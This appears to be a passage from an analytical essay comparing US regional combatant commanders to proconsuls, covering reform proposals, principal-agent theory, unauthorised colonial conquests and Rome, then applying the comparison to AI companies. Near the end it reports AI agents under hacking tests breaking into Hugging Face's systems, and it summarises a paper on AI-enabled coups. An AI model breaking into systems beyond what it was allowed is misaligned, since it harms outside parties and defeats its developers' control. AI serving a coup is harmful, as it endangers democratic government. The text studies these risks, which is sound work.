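The commands also set up joint interagency coordination groups, in which civilians from several agencies help each headquarters plan. Below the headquarters, joint interagency task forces bring agencies together to work on one region or country. Robert Pope (2014), in *US Interagency Regional Foreign Policy Implementation*, concluded that all these arrangements had brought the agencies only "a short way toward true unity of effort". He also thought they had done little to give American foreign policy a civilian face.

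Pope wanted a much larger reform, so he had a reason to find the existing ones inadequate. But he was an Air Force colonel at Central Command, not a diplomat with a grievance. The State Department had also made the adviser's job less attractive with its 2013 message on performance evaluations.

Africa Command let a diplomat direct some of its plans, whereas a political adviser could only comment on them. Ambassador Mary Carlin Yates became its deputy for civil-military activities shortly before it became fully operational in October 2008. Caudill, Leonard and Thresher's *The Case for Strengthening the Department of State* describes her as the first senior civilian from outside the Defense Department to join a combatant command's own structure. She was responsible for the policy, resources and assessment of the command's security cooperation, meaning its training, equipment and exercises for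 foreign forces.

She had authority only within the command, not over the embassies in Africa or the State Department's programmes and regional bureaus. If she wanted an embassy to help a country's courts while the command trained that country's army, she had to ask the ambassador, just as a general would have to.

Her appointment also did not address the main African objection. Gerald Loftus, a former diplomat, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that there was "clear reluctance" across Africa to host a foreign military presence. African governments and the public had already begun to complain that American engagement was becoming more military. Loftus contrasted about 50 ambassadors, who had small funds for projects such as village schools, with one commander whose whole job was Africa. He expected the headquarters to move from Germany to Africa, but it is still in Stuttgart.

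### Does a diplomat on the staff strengthen the commander?

Caudill, Leonard and Thresher, who were serving in the Air Force, Army and Marine Corps, thought that putting diplomats inside the commands could make the original problem worse. They cited a State Department advisory committee, which reported in January 2008 that foreign governments had come to see the regional commander as the most influential American official in the region. The committee mentioned the commander's resources, frequent travel, and even the effect of arriving by military aircraft with a uniformed entourage. An ambassador in that entourage might make the commander look even more influential.

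An African defence minister might want patrol boats and also have a complaint about American policy towards a neighbouring country. If the commander visits with a senior diplomat, the minister can raise both at one meeting, which is convenient but gives the minister less reason to call the embassy.

Admiral Foggo's political adviser organised conferences in Naples for ambassadors. That fits this worry, since Foggo might have found it harder to host the ambassadors without a diplomat on his staff. Larry Butler's experience as civilian deputy at European Command suggests the opposite, because he based the command's plan for each country on the embassy's strategy.

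A diplomat inside a command may make it both more helpful to ambassadors and, for the same reason, more useful to foreign governments. The evidence so far is mostly testimony from people describing their own work, as Foggo and Butler were. A better test would compare how often foreign ministers went to the commander and how often they went to the embassy, before and after a civilian deputy arrived.

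In his foreword to Pope's book, Tom Countryman, an assistant secretary of state, wrote that few recipients of American military aid knew it came from the State Department's budget, because the regional commander delivered it so visibly. Foreign governments that credit the commander for this aid may also credit him for the diplomats' advice. But Countryman thought communication between the State and Defense departments was as strong as he had seen in thirty years, and said that officers and diplomats had learned to respect each other in Iraq and Afghanistan. His foreword is indirect evidence that serving together improved cooperation more than it changed who got credit for the aid.

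### Ordering the State Department to lead

Presidents also used directives to try to settle who should lead. In 1997, after the interventions in Haiti and Bosnia, President Clinton told agencies to plan together for complicated operations abroad. In December 2005 President Bush went further and put the State Department in charge of coordinating and leading reconstruction in unstable countries.

The department had created an office for this work in 2004. Caudill and colleagues report that in August 2007 the office had eleven trained people ready for immediate deployment, and the department expected to have 33 in 2008. The office also had to work through the regional bureaus and other agencies, and many of its supporters worried that it could not compel them to cooperate.

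Meanwhile the Pentagon obtained $50 million from Congress for its attempt to reopen Iraq's state-owned factories, the project that Ambassador Ryan Crocker later resisted. The President had ordered the State Department to lead, but the Pentagon had a plan and the money to start on it. Caudill and colleagues saw a further danger, because each time the Pentagon filled a gap, more people concluded that it should be in charge.

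### A civilian equal for each region

To restore the diplomats' lead, Caudill and colleagues proposed a new post, the Regional Chief of Mission. Each chief would have had one of the State Department's six regional bureaus as staff. The bureaus were three layers below the Secretary of State, and their heads all worked in Washington. The new chiefs would have reported directly to the Secretary, as commanders report to the Secretary of Defense.

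The proposal would also have required the two departments to use the same regional boundaries. In 2008 the State Department's bureau for the Middle East and North Africa had to deal with three regional commands, and the head of Central Command had to deal with three bureaus and several special envoys. Each commander would instead have had one civilian counterpart, and their staffs would have shared a planning cell.

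Suppose a civil war in West Africa sends refugees into four neighbouring countries. Today each American ambassador deals with one government, while Africa Command can plan for the whole area. A Regional Chief of Mission could have made a civilian plan for all five countries, moved money between the embassies, and agreed with the commander on what the troops should do. The ambassadors would have remained the President's representatives in their countries, and the chief would have influenced them mainly through the region's budget.

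The Small Wars Journal essay proposed a similar official, the Regional Ambassador, but gave the post "exclusive authority" over the embassies in its region. The Regional Ambassador and the commander would ideally work in the same building and submit a joint budget, which would give each a reason to help the other. One of them would have sole charge of each operation, by default the civilian. The National Security Council would settle disputes.

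The essay also offered an explanation for why the State Department had not defended its position more forcefully. It drew on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that an agency may refuse new work that does not fit its idea of itself, even when the work comes with a bigger budget. Diplomats saw their job as running embassies and maintaining relationships. In the 1940s the State Department opposed taking control of national intelligence, but in the 1980s it fought hard to keep using foreign builders for its embassies. The essay predicted that powerful regional posts would give diplomats a broader view of their job, but they might equally have treated those posts as a distraction from the embassies.

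The reader who had criticised the essay's focus on regions thought the plan was one step away from a "Viceroy" model. Each region would have two senior officials with direct lines to the President, so people would soon ask whose decision counted and want one person in charge. The reader also feared that the embassies would become little more than "over-staffed consulates". The essay proposed letting the National Security Council decide, so serious disputes would still have gone to Washington, as they already do under the President's letters to ambassadors.

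Pope avoided the problem of two equal leaders by putting the diplomat in charge. His "US regional mission", led by the State Department, would have directed all American foreign policy activities in a region, including those of the combatant command and the embassies. In a crisis, it would have created a task force and chosen its leader from whichever agency suited the work. Pope argued that a regional body was needed because Washington could not supervise daily work worldwide and an embassy could not share resources between countries. Much diplomacy was also already regional, conducted through bodies such as the African Union.

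In *United States Operational Commands*, Marine major Stuart Scheller (2019) applied the logic of the Goldwater-Nichols Act to the whole government. He proposed a regional organisation under a civilian commander appointed by the President. The State Department, the Defense Department and other agencies would provide people and resources, which the commander would use as today's commanders use forces from the Army and Navy.

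Other reformers wanted to mix soldiers and civilians more closely instead of giving the diplomats their own leader. Mitchell Thompson (2006), a retired Army officer and former attaché in Israel and Jordan, argued for this in "Breaking the Proconsulate", which the Army War College's quarterly Parameters (2005) had published in full. According to Zenpundit's blog post on the article, *Calling for a “Global CORDS” in the Terror War*, Thompson thought the existing coordination between agencies did not work. His model was CORDS, a Vietnam War programme that put civilian and military advisers into a single organisation. But CORDS was part of the military command in Saigon, so it is a better precedent for cooperation than for leadership by diplomats.

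### Why no one created the post

Congress would have had to change the law to give a single civilian authority over both a combatant command and the embassies. Pope also expected resistance from the agencies and problems with cost, staff and regional boundaries. Countryman praised the proposal as bold, but warned that agencies would fight just as hard over a shrinking budget.

Caudill and colleagues thought the State Department was in a weak position to ask for more money. Military spending supports factories and payrolls in congressional districts, while many politicians see diplomacy as money sent abroad. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates publicly supported a bigger budget for the diplomats. He pointed out that their entire $36 billion request for foreign affairs was less than the Pentagon spent on health care.

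It probably also mattered who made the proposals. Caudill, Leonard, Thresher, Pope and Scheller were all serving in the armed forces, most of them as students, and had no power to reorganise the State Department. Several of these plans would have hurt the diplomats who did have some power, because assistant secretaries would have lost their bureaus and ambassadors would have gained another superior. According to the Small Wars Journal essay, Gates had argued for a larger State Department more loudly than any recent Secretary of State.

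A civilian regional chief might not have fixed the problems Scheller described either. Scheller listed Iraq, Libya and Somalia among the failures of coordination, but accepted that some failures came from poor strategic decisions. A well-run regional headquarters could have planned better for the aftermath of the Iraq invasion, but it would not have decided whether to invade. A regional chief would also have depended on the President's attention, and one whom the White House ignored might have done no better than Ambassador Bridget Brink did in Kyiv in 2025.

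### The plan to merge the commands

In December 2025 the Washington Post reported a plan to reduce the number of combatant commands from eleven to eight. According to the report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Pentagon plan calls for major power shifts within U.S. military* (2025), the Joint Staff prepared the plan after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for ways to improve how the military commands its troops. Three government sources gave The Intercept a similar account.

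| New command | Existing commands under it |
|---|---|
| International Command | Central, European and Africa Commands |
| Americas Command | Northern and Southern Commands |

Pacific Command and the other five commands would not have changed. An unnamed senior defence official said the purpose was to speed up decisions and help commanders adapt. The plan would also have cut the number of four-star officers reporting to Hegseth, and it matched the administration's wish to move resources from Europe and the Middle East to the Americas.

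The plan's reported aims did not include returning work to diplomats. The Intercept's *Failed U.S. Military Effort in Africa is on the Chopping Block* (2026) described the plan as curtailing the commanders' power, but linked this to Hegseth's campaign to have fewer generals and to the new priority for the Americas. Military planners valued the commanders' regional contacts. They considered a Pentagon headquarters that could take control of forces anywhere during a war, but the idea did badly in exercises, and senior officers worried that the headquarters would lack the existing commands' expertise and relationships.

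The merger could still have reduced the commanders' diplomacy. The heads of Central, European and Africa Commands would have answered to another officer instead of the Secretary of Defense, which might have lowered their standing with foreign presidents. But the head of International Command would have covered an area from Iceland to Kazakhstan and South Africa. No assistant secretary of state covers a region that large, so the gap between the most senior officer and the most senior diplomat might have grown.

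Chuck Hagel, a former defense secretary, thought separate commands were better at "heading off problems before they become big problems" and worried that merging too many would weaken this ability. His argument depends on the commands' peacetime work preventing crises, but Admiral Blair's contacts did not prevent one in East Timor.

According to The Intercept, General Michael Langley, then the head of Africa Command, used his farewell tour in 2025 to implore African ministers and heads of state to help save the command. He was asking them to lobby Washington for an organisation that African governments had been reluctant to host eighteen years earlier. Few ambassadors could have taken such a request to so many presidents, but The Intercept judged in January 2026 that his effort had failed.

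### What Congress did

Lawmakers on the armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had told them almost nothing. In section 916 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, they required a detailed blueprint of any merger of geographic combatant commands, including its cost and its effects on America's alliances (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Pentagon could not spend money on the change until at least 60 days after delivering the blueprint. President Trump signed the act on 18 December (The White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025).

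The following month a senior Africa Command official said there was "no decision" on a merger, according to Breaking Defense's *No decision yet on AFRICOM's future as terror groups become more cohesive* (2026). The official argued that the United States needed some organisation that focused on Africa every day. On 1 October 2026 The Korea Times listed eleven combatant commands, and Hegseth had just announced a twelfth. The Pentagon had not carried out the merger by then, though it does not seem to have said publicly that it has abandoned the plan.

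It merged some headquarters at a lower level instead. In December 2025 the Army combined several into a Western Hemisphere Command under a four-star general. In August 2026 Southern Command created a joint task force for the Americas, which absorbed the operation that had attacked alleged drug boats. Peralta (2026) reported in *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere* that the task force would make it easier to coordinate with partner countries' armed forces. These changes are therefore more likely to increase military contact with Latin American governments than to give diplomats a larger role.

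In the House, August Pfluger's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) proposed a review that would develop at least four alternative structures for the commands and estimate the cost of each. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write six regional commands into law, including one for Africa, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. At present the President decides which commands exist. If the summary is right and the bill passes, a president would probably have to ask Congress before merging Africa Command into another. The bill would also have each command direct security cooperation in its region, the work that has given commanders so much to offer foreign governments.

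## Do agents who act far from the capital usually gain power beyond their remit?

People who call American commanders proconsuls often imply that there is a general pattern, in which a government sends someone to a distant region with an army and that person ends up with more power than anyone intended. They can mean at least three different things by this:

- The agent exceeds orders. A general who is supposed to guard a border crosses it and conquers the next kingdom.
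- The agent receives more work. The general's superiors keep adding tasks because he is already there and has the people to do them.
- The agent becomes indispensable. The general knows the local rulers so well that his superiors are afraid to replace or overrule him.

Strictly speaking, a general goes beyond his remit only when he exceeds his orders. When his superiors give him more tasks, his remit grows, as it did when Defense Secretary Cohen told the commanders to "shape" their regions. An indispensable general may never have to disobey, because his superiors stop giving him orders he would dislike.

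It is also hard to show that any of this "usually" happens, because we would need to know how many agents had a chance to gain power, including those who did not take it. The best research is about agents who exceeded orders. It shows that agents did this often enough to change the map of the world, but not that most did.

### Working and shirking

Economists and political scientists study these problems with principal-agent theory. A principal delegates a task to an agent, and trouble can arise if the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. A car owner has this problem with a mechanic, who knows more about what is wrong with the car and earns more from a bigger repair. Similarly, a general who dislikes a proposed mission can exaggerate how many troops it would need.

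Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, applied the theory to American civilians and their armed forces. In his terms, officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue their own goals instead, even if they do so diligently. Civilians decide how closely to monitor officers based on how burdensome monitoring is. Officers then decide whether to obey based on how likely they are to be caught and punished. According to *Agency Theory*, an article that assesses Feaver's model for African countries, earlier theorists had assumed that punishment was automatic. Feaver thought that civilians often let a general's shirking go unpunished.

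Suppose a commander wants to promise a foreign army some training that Washington has not approved. The promise is worth 10 points to him, and punishment would cost him 40. There is a 50 percent chance that Washington finds out, and a 40 percent chance that it punishes him if it does. His expected loss is

0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8.

This is less than 10, so he makes the promise. If Washington watches him more closely and raises the chance of discovery to 80 percent, his expected loss rises to 12.8 and he obeys. If the promise would leave Washington 15 points worse off, closer supervision is worthwhile if it uses up 5 points, but not if it uses up 20.

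Suppose the commander is popular and the President is weak, so the chance of punishment falls to 20 percent. Even under close supervision, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 × 40 = 6.4, and the commander makes the promise. Washington has used resources to detect disobedience that it will probably ignore. A commander who is about to retire and has only 15 points to lose also makes the promise, since the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.4 × 15 = 4.8. But a commander who agrees with Washington's policy gains nothing from the promise and needs no supervision.

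This is much simpler than Feaver's model, which includes officers' concern for honour. *Principled Agents* (2017) revises his theory to give more weight to the culture of each service, so a Marine and an admiral might respond differently to the same odds.

*Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003) summarises how Feaver used the theory to explain American history. During the Cold War, officers often disagreed with civilians but mostly obeyed, because they expected to be punished otherwise. Truman had shown that even an unpopular president would dismiss a military hero. In the 1990s, civilians still watched officers closely, but the disagreements were wider, and officers doubted that President Clinton was strong enough to punish them.

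This would help explain why complaints about the commanders began in the 1990s, but Owens's version has problems. He writes both that civilians monitored the military intrusively under Clinton and that there was "practically no civilian oversight" in those years. He also counts officers' criticism of the plan for postwar Iraq as shirking. Under a definition that broad, shirking is easy to find and tells us little about whether commanders gained power.

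Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compared MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who helped defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell finished his term as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The two cases support Feaver's point that punishment is not automatic, though they can't establish a rule. Powell worked in the Pentagon, a few miles from the White House, so an agent does not have to be far away to resist a principal successfully.

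Feaver's theory fits General Zinni's quarrels with the Pentagon better than it fits his diplomacy, most of which he did on instructions. However, *Agency Theory* explains that the civilians in Feaver's theory want the military to carry out their orders and also to avoid anything that weakens civilian control in the long run. A commander could therefore obey every order and still shirk, for example by encouraging foreign leaders to think that civilians in Washington did not matter. That kind of shirking would be very hard to detect, and a Secretary of Defense who liked the results might not want to look for it.

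### Territory seized without orders

In late 1842 Sir Charles Napier, a major general of the British East India Company, decided to conquer Sind, in what is now Pakistan. He had no authorisation, and wrote in his journal, "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so". By the following spring he had defeated its rulers and taken a territory the size of New York State.

Officials in London were furious. The Company's directors wanted to give Sind back, and Prime Minister Robert Peel privately called the affair disgraceful. But Britain kept it. British soldiers had died for Sind, and no other great power had much interest in the place. William Gladstone, a member of the cabinet, later recalled that keeping it seemed less harmful than abandoning it.

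In *Inadvertent Expansion* (Anderson, 2024), the political scientist Nicholas Anderson uses the title phrase for cases where people on the edge of a state or empire take territory without authorisation from the capital. To find out how common this was, he collected 258 cases from 1816 to 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by force or coercion and meant to keep it. He looked for evidence of who had ordered each acquisition, and counted it as intentional if the head of government or a senior minister had approved it in advance.

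Anderson could classify 251 of the cases, and 55 of them, or 22 percent, were unauthorised. (In an earlier article, *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, he put the share at nearly 25 percent.) Britain and France account for 39 of the 55. The share was much higher in some conditions than in others:

| Condition | Share of acquisitions that were unauthorised |
|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% |
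| No telegraph station | 38% |
| High risk of trouble with other powers | 9% |
| Low risk | 32% |

Telegraphs spread over time and reached nearby places first, so the difference might have been due more to date or distance. When Anderson controlled for both and for several other factors, a telegraph station still made an acquisition 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorised, and high risk made it 14 points less likely. The result for risk is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 cases took place.

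Without a telegraph, capitals struggled to control distant agents. When a British commodore started a war in Burma in 1852, a message to London and its reply took about four months. Shortly before Britain's agent in southern Africa conquered Zululand without orders in 1879, the colonial secretary complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." Anderson adds that a cable did not give capitals full control, because they still depended on their agents for information. Russian officers in Central Asia could argue for an attack using facts that nobody in Saint Petersburg could check.

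Once an agent had taken a territory, the government at home found it hard to give back. It had already spent money and lost lives on the conquest, the public often sided with the conquerors, and ministers feared that a retreat would look weak. Some agents exploited this. When Cecil Rhodes set out in 1890 to take what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel obliged to rescue them. Agents could therefore expect a reward at least as often as a punishment, which made what Feaver calls shirking very attractive.

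Governments refused seized territory mainly because keeping it risked a serious conflict. Russia returned the Ili region to China in 1881, after occupying it for almost ten years, because it feared a war. Italy rejected the port of Fiume, which the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio had seized in 1919, because it feared how France, Britain and the United States would react.

As a general, Andrew Jackson seized Florida from Spain in 1818 without authorisation, and President Monroe's administration decided to keep it. As President in 1836 and 1837, he passed up the chance to acquire Texas because he thought it would mean war with Mexico. Jackson was bolder as a general on the frontier than as President, so a government can't always avoid these disputes by choosing agents with a more obedient temperament.

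### What the 22 percent leaves out

Anderson's data do not show how often governments kept what their agents had taken, because he included only territory that the capital kept. When an official claimed an island and London quietly told him to leave, historians often had no reason to write about it. Governments kept half of all seizures if they rejected another 55, but only about a tenth if they rejected another 500. Anderson also studied five rejected cases and five accepted ones in detail, but he chose them in pairs to compare the reasons, so they do not show the rate either.

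The 22 percent is also a share of conquests, not of agents. Great powers must have had thousands of officers, governors and traders on their frontiers during this period, and most of them conquered nothing. Anderson's work therefore shows that agents regularly exceeded their orders, but not that a typical agent did, though he thinks there were more unauthorised conquests than he could find because some governments hid their loss of control.

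Anderson concludes that the last documented case involving a great power was Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. The problem has continued among smaller countries, and he cites data suggesting that armed forces may have acted without civilian orders in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950.

The Secretary of Defense can telephone an American commander at any time, so a commander today is unlikely to surprise Washington with anything as large as the conquest of Sind. But fast communication is not always enough to prevent this. The Japanese army in Manchuria had modern communications with Tokyo, and invaded anyway because the civilian government was too weak to control it.

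Smaller surprises are still possible. If a command works for months on a plan to equip a foreign navy before diplomats see it, the diplomats face a mild form of Gladstone's problem.

### How Rome controlled its proconsuls, and how it failed

Each year the Roman Republic elected two consuls, who commanded its armies. A year was long enough for a war in central Italy but not for one overseas. In 326 BC the Romans let a consul who was besieging Naples keep his command after his year ended, acting *pro consule*, "in place of a consul". As the empire grew, there were too few magistrates to govern it, so the Senate made such extensions routine.

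The Latin word *provincia* first meant a magistrate's task, much like a remit, and only later a territory. The Senate decided which provinces the consuls would receive and voted them troops and money. The consuls usually drew lots to decide who got which province. A governor had great power in his province but could face prosecution for extortion when he came home.

These controls weakened in the last century of the Republic. Politicians learned to bypass the Senate by having the popular assembly grant long commands over huge areas. In 67 BC the assembly put Pompey in charge of a war against pirates throughout the Mediterranean, and the next year it gave him command of the war in Asia Minor as well. The voters had enlarged his remit, so he gained this power without exceeding it.

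The armies also changed, as soldiers came to serve for years under one general and rely on him for plunder and for land when they left. In 88 BC Sulla's enemies had the assembly transfer his command to a rival, and he led his army into Rome to get it back.

Julius Caesar gained power in all three ways. In 59 BC the assembly gave him a five-year command, which a later law extended by another five. He took over four legions and raised more on his own initiative. In 56 BC the Senate agreed to pay for the new legions, much as London later accepted Napier's conquest. By the time the Senate ordered him to give up his army in 49 BC, the soldiers were loyal to him. He crossed into Italy and started a civil war.

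A long command and a devoted army did not always lead to this. Lucullus fought in Asia Minor for years before Pompey took over the command, and his critics accused him of prolonging the war for his own benefit. An agent whose importance depends on a problem does have a reason not to solve it, but Rome was able to replace Lucullus. When Pompey came home in 62 BC, his army could have taken Rome, but he disbanded it.

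American commanders are more like the early proconsuls than like Caesar. They usually serve about three years, while Caesar had nine in Gaul. Caesar used the plunder from his wars to pay soldiers and buy political support in Rome, but a regional commander has to ask the Joint Staff for extra office positions. His troops depend on their services, not on him, for pay and promotion. MacArthur was probably as popular as any Roman general when Truman dismissed him in 1951, but he went home without his army and complained to Congress.

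The Roman evidence also has a selection problem. Cicero governed Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey, from 51 to 50 BC, and he begged his friends in Rome not to let anyone extend his year. We know this because hundreds of his letters survive. We often know little more than the names of other governors who served a quiet year and left on time, so the famous examples are mostly men like Caesar. People who argue from the American cases make a similar mistake if they count Zinni and Clark but leave out the heads of Transportation Command, who never gained comparable influence abroad.

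## Could the teams that deploy AI gain power in the same way?

AI developers divide their work somewhat as the US military does. Researchers and engineers train a model, much as the Army trains a tank crew. A deployment team then puts the model to use, for customers or inside the company, much as a regional command uses troops from the services. If using those troops helped commanders gain influence beyond their remit, using models might do the same for deployment teams.

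Writers on the commanders do not seem to have applied their case to AI companies, and people in the AI industry have drawn other comparisons. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, likened outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Earlier that year he had proposed a government agency for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Both comparisons concern outside supervision, whereas the analogy with the commands concerns power inside a company and is untested.

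The analogy with regional commanders also fails in one respect, because a company keeps the model it releases. The people who trained the model can go on using it, whereas the Army can't use a battalion in Texas while it is deployed in Africa.

The commanders' case suggests what to look for in teams that deploy AI. The commanders dealt directly with foreign leaders, had things to offer them, often knew more about their regions than officials in Washington did, and had weak civilian counterparts.

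### Who gets the full version of Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI had to make an unusually important decision about access to its new model, Astra, the first it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this rating means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two more that nobody had disclosed.

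These abilities could help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. OpenAI therefore planned to release Astra widely but limit its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers" at first, then give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same limits.

Ordinary users would get a much stricter model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. This makes an exemption more valuable. A hospital's security team that is repeatedly refused has a good reason to get to know whoever can grant one, just as defence ministers got to know regional commanders.

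OpenAI did not name the people who would choose the testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. Rajic is probably the closest equivalent to a commander here, because his job is to deal with outsiders and he needs something to offer them. But there is no public evidence that he picked the testers or disagreed with anyone about them.

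OpenAI announced the limits in the company's name and based them on its Preparedness Framework, a set of company-wide safety rules. It had also delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. So the visible influence went to OpenAI as a whole. Employees may have had a lot of say over individual customers, but outsiders would struggle to find out.

Suppose a foreign government's cyber agency applies to Daybreak Blue. If an OpenAI employee approved the application without permission, her managers could fire her. But suppose she gets permission, the agency likes working with her, and OpenAI asks her to look after five more governments. After a few years, officials in those governments may trust only her, and her managers may hesitate to overrule her. She would have gained power without disobeying anyone, as some commanders did.

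### Governments mostly dealt with the chief executives

When AI companies dealt with governments in public in 2026, their leaders usually represented them. On 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the United Nations Security Council with Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes Altman as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. The next day, Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended a White House dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

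Few ambassadors or generals address the Security Council, so these men had access. It's harder to show that they changed anything. Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a way for countries to report serious accidents to one another. The British and French foreign ministers also wanted governments to do more. But the United States opposed a global regulator, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice.

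The United States and China were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, which resembles one of Amodei's requests. But those discussions began before his speech, so the idea can't have come from it.

Altman told the Council that nobody should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, put more responsibility on the companies. He argued that the race between them was "the product of choices" they had made.

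An older case follows the same pattern. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next major model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the agreement himself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The institute's staff, though, presumably worked with OpenAI employees far below him.

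The military equivalent would be the Secretary of Defense making Zinni's visits to the Gulf in person. This counts against the idea that deployment teams have become proconsuls, but the evidence is one-sided because reporters attend Security Council meetings and don't usually watch an employee help a ministry set up a model. Nobody seems to have followed a deployment team the way Dana Priest followed the commanders.

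### There is no ambassador for AI

The commanders had weak civilian counterparts, but no federal law gives anyone authority comparable to an ambassador's over how AI companies deploy their models. The Trump administration encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Amodei wanted a stronger counterpart. The Decoder reported that he called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and the automation of AI research. A government agency would then be able to block or withdraw a model if the risk was unacceptable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a possible law that would also limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,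 by the commentator thezvi, Amodei presented these ideas as a minimum and opposed broadly overriding state laws.

If Congress took up Amodei's outline, his company would have helped to design its own regulator. Amodei may have good ideas, and he has more technical knowledge to draw on than most legislators. But relying on him could leave Congress in a poor position to restrain his company, just as the State Department would have struggled to restrain a general it depended on to write the ambassador's job description.

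State governments can act without waiting for Congress. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if a court agrees, a lawsuit mostly deals with harm that has already happened, whereas an ambassador can refuse a team clearance before it arrives.

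AI companies most clearly meet the condition of having a weak counterpart, but this gives more freedom to the company as a whole, not to the deployment team in particular.

### Does earning the money give deployment teams an advantage?

Deployment teams have an advantage that the commanders never had, because they bring in money. Customers pay to use a company's models, and the company can spend that money on training the next one. A sales chief who brings in a tenth of the company's revenue can therefore argue that losing one large customer would delay the next model. Central Command doesn't earn any money for the Navy, so Zinni had no similar argument to use against the service chiefs.

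The revenue belongs to the company, though, and the chief executive can give it to someone else. Altman promised that at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power would go to safety work. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, claimed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, according to The Decoder. If Leike was right, even a public commitment did not guarantee a team its resources. Sales teams probably get resources more easily than safety teams, because a company can immediately see the revenue they bring in. But commercial interests may not always prevail either. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

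An AI company's chief executive stands above both the training and deployment teams, much as the President and the Secretary of Defense stand above both the services and the commands. But Congress wrote the division between the services and the commands into law, and gave commanders powers that a Secretary can't abolish by reorganising the department. A chief executive can usually merge the two teams, or move a customer from one manager to another, without a legislature's approval. A deployment team's power therefore depends much more on its superiors' goodwill than a commander's does.

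### The people who train models have them first

Staff who work with customers learn things their superiors may not know, such as which safeguards annoy people and what a foreign ministry really wants. But in 2026, much of the most important information was about models that no customer had used. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It had seen test scores for unreleased models, which outsiders normally can't see.

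Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up. According to ETV Bharat, he also pointed out that most research happens inside the leading companies, so policymakers struggle to judge how fast AI is advancing. Russian officers in Central Asia had a similar information advantage over the government in Saint Petersburg. In Anthropic's case, though, researchers and executives had the advantage over people outside the company.

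Training and testing can also affect outsiders directly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. No deployment team had sold these agents to anyone, so the military equivalent would be recruits attacking a foreign country from their training camp.

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It also stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before allowing it again. The company said the cost and the delays to its research were great. Once its leaders knew there was a problem, they could evidently restrain the researchers.

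Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might well reduce misuse, but it would also leave customer-facing teams with less to offer, while people inside the company used models that nobody else had. Some deployment staff would still be important, because running models for a company's own researchers is also deployment.

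### Could insiders use AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raised a much more extreme version of this worry in *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought in 2025. They argued that a very small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

People who plan a coup have always needed help, as Sulla needed his soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues thought AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

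- A political or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
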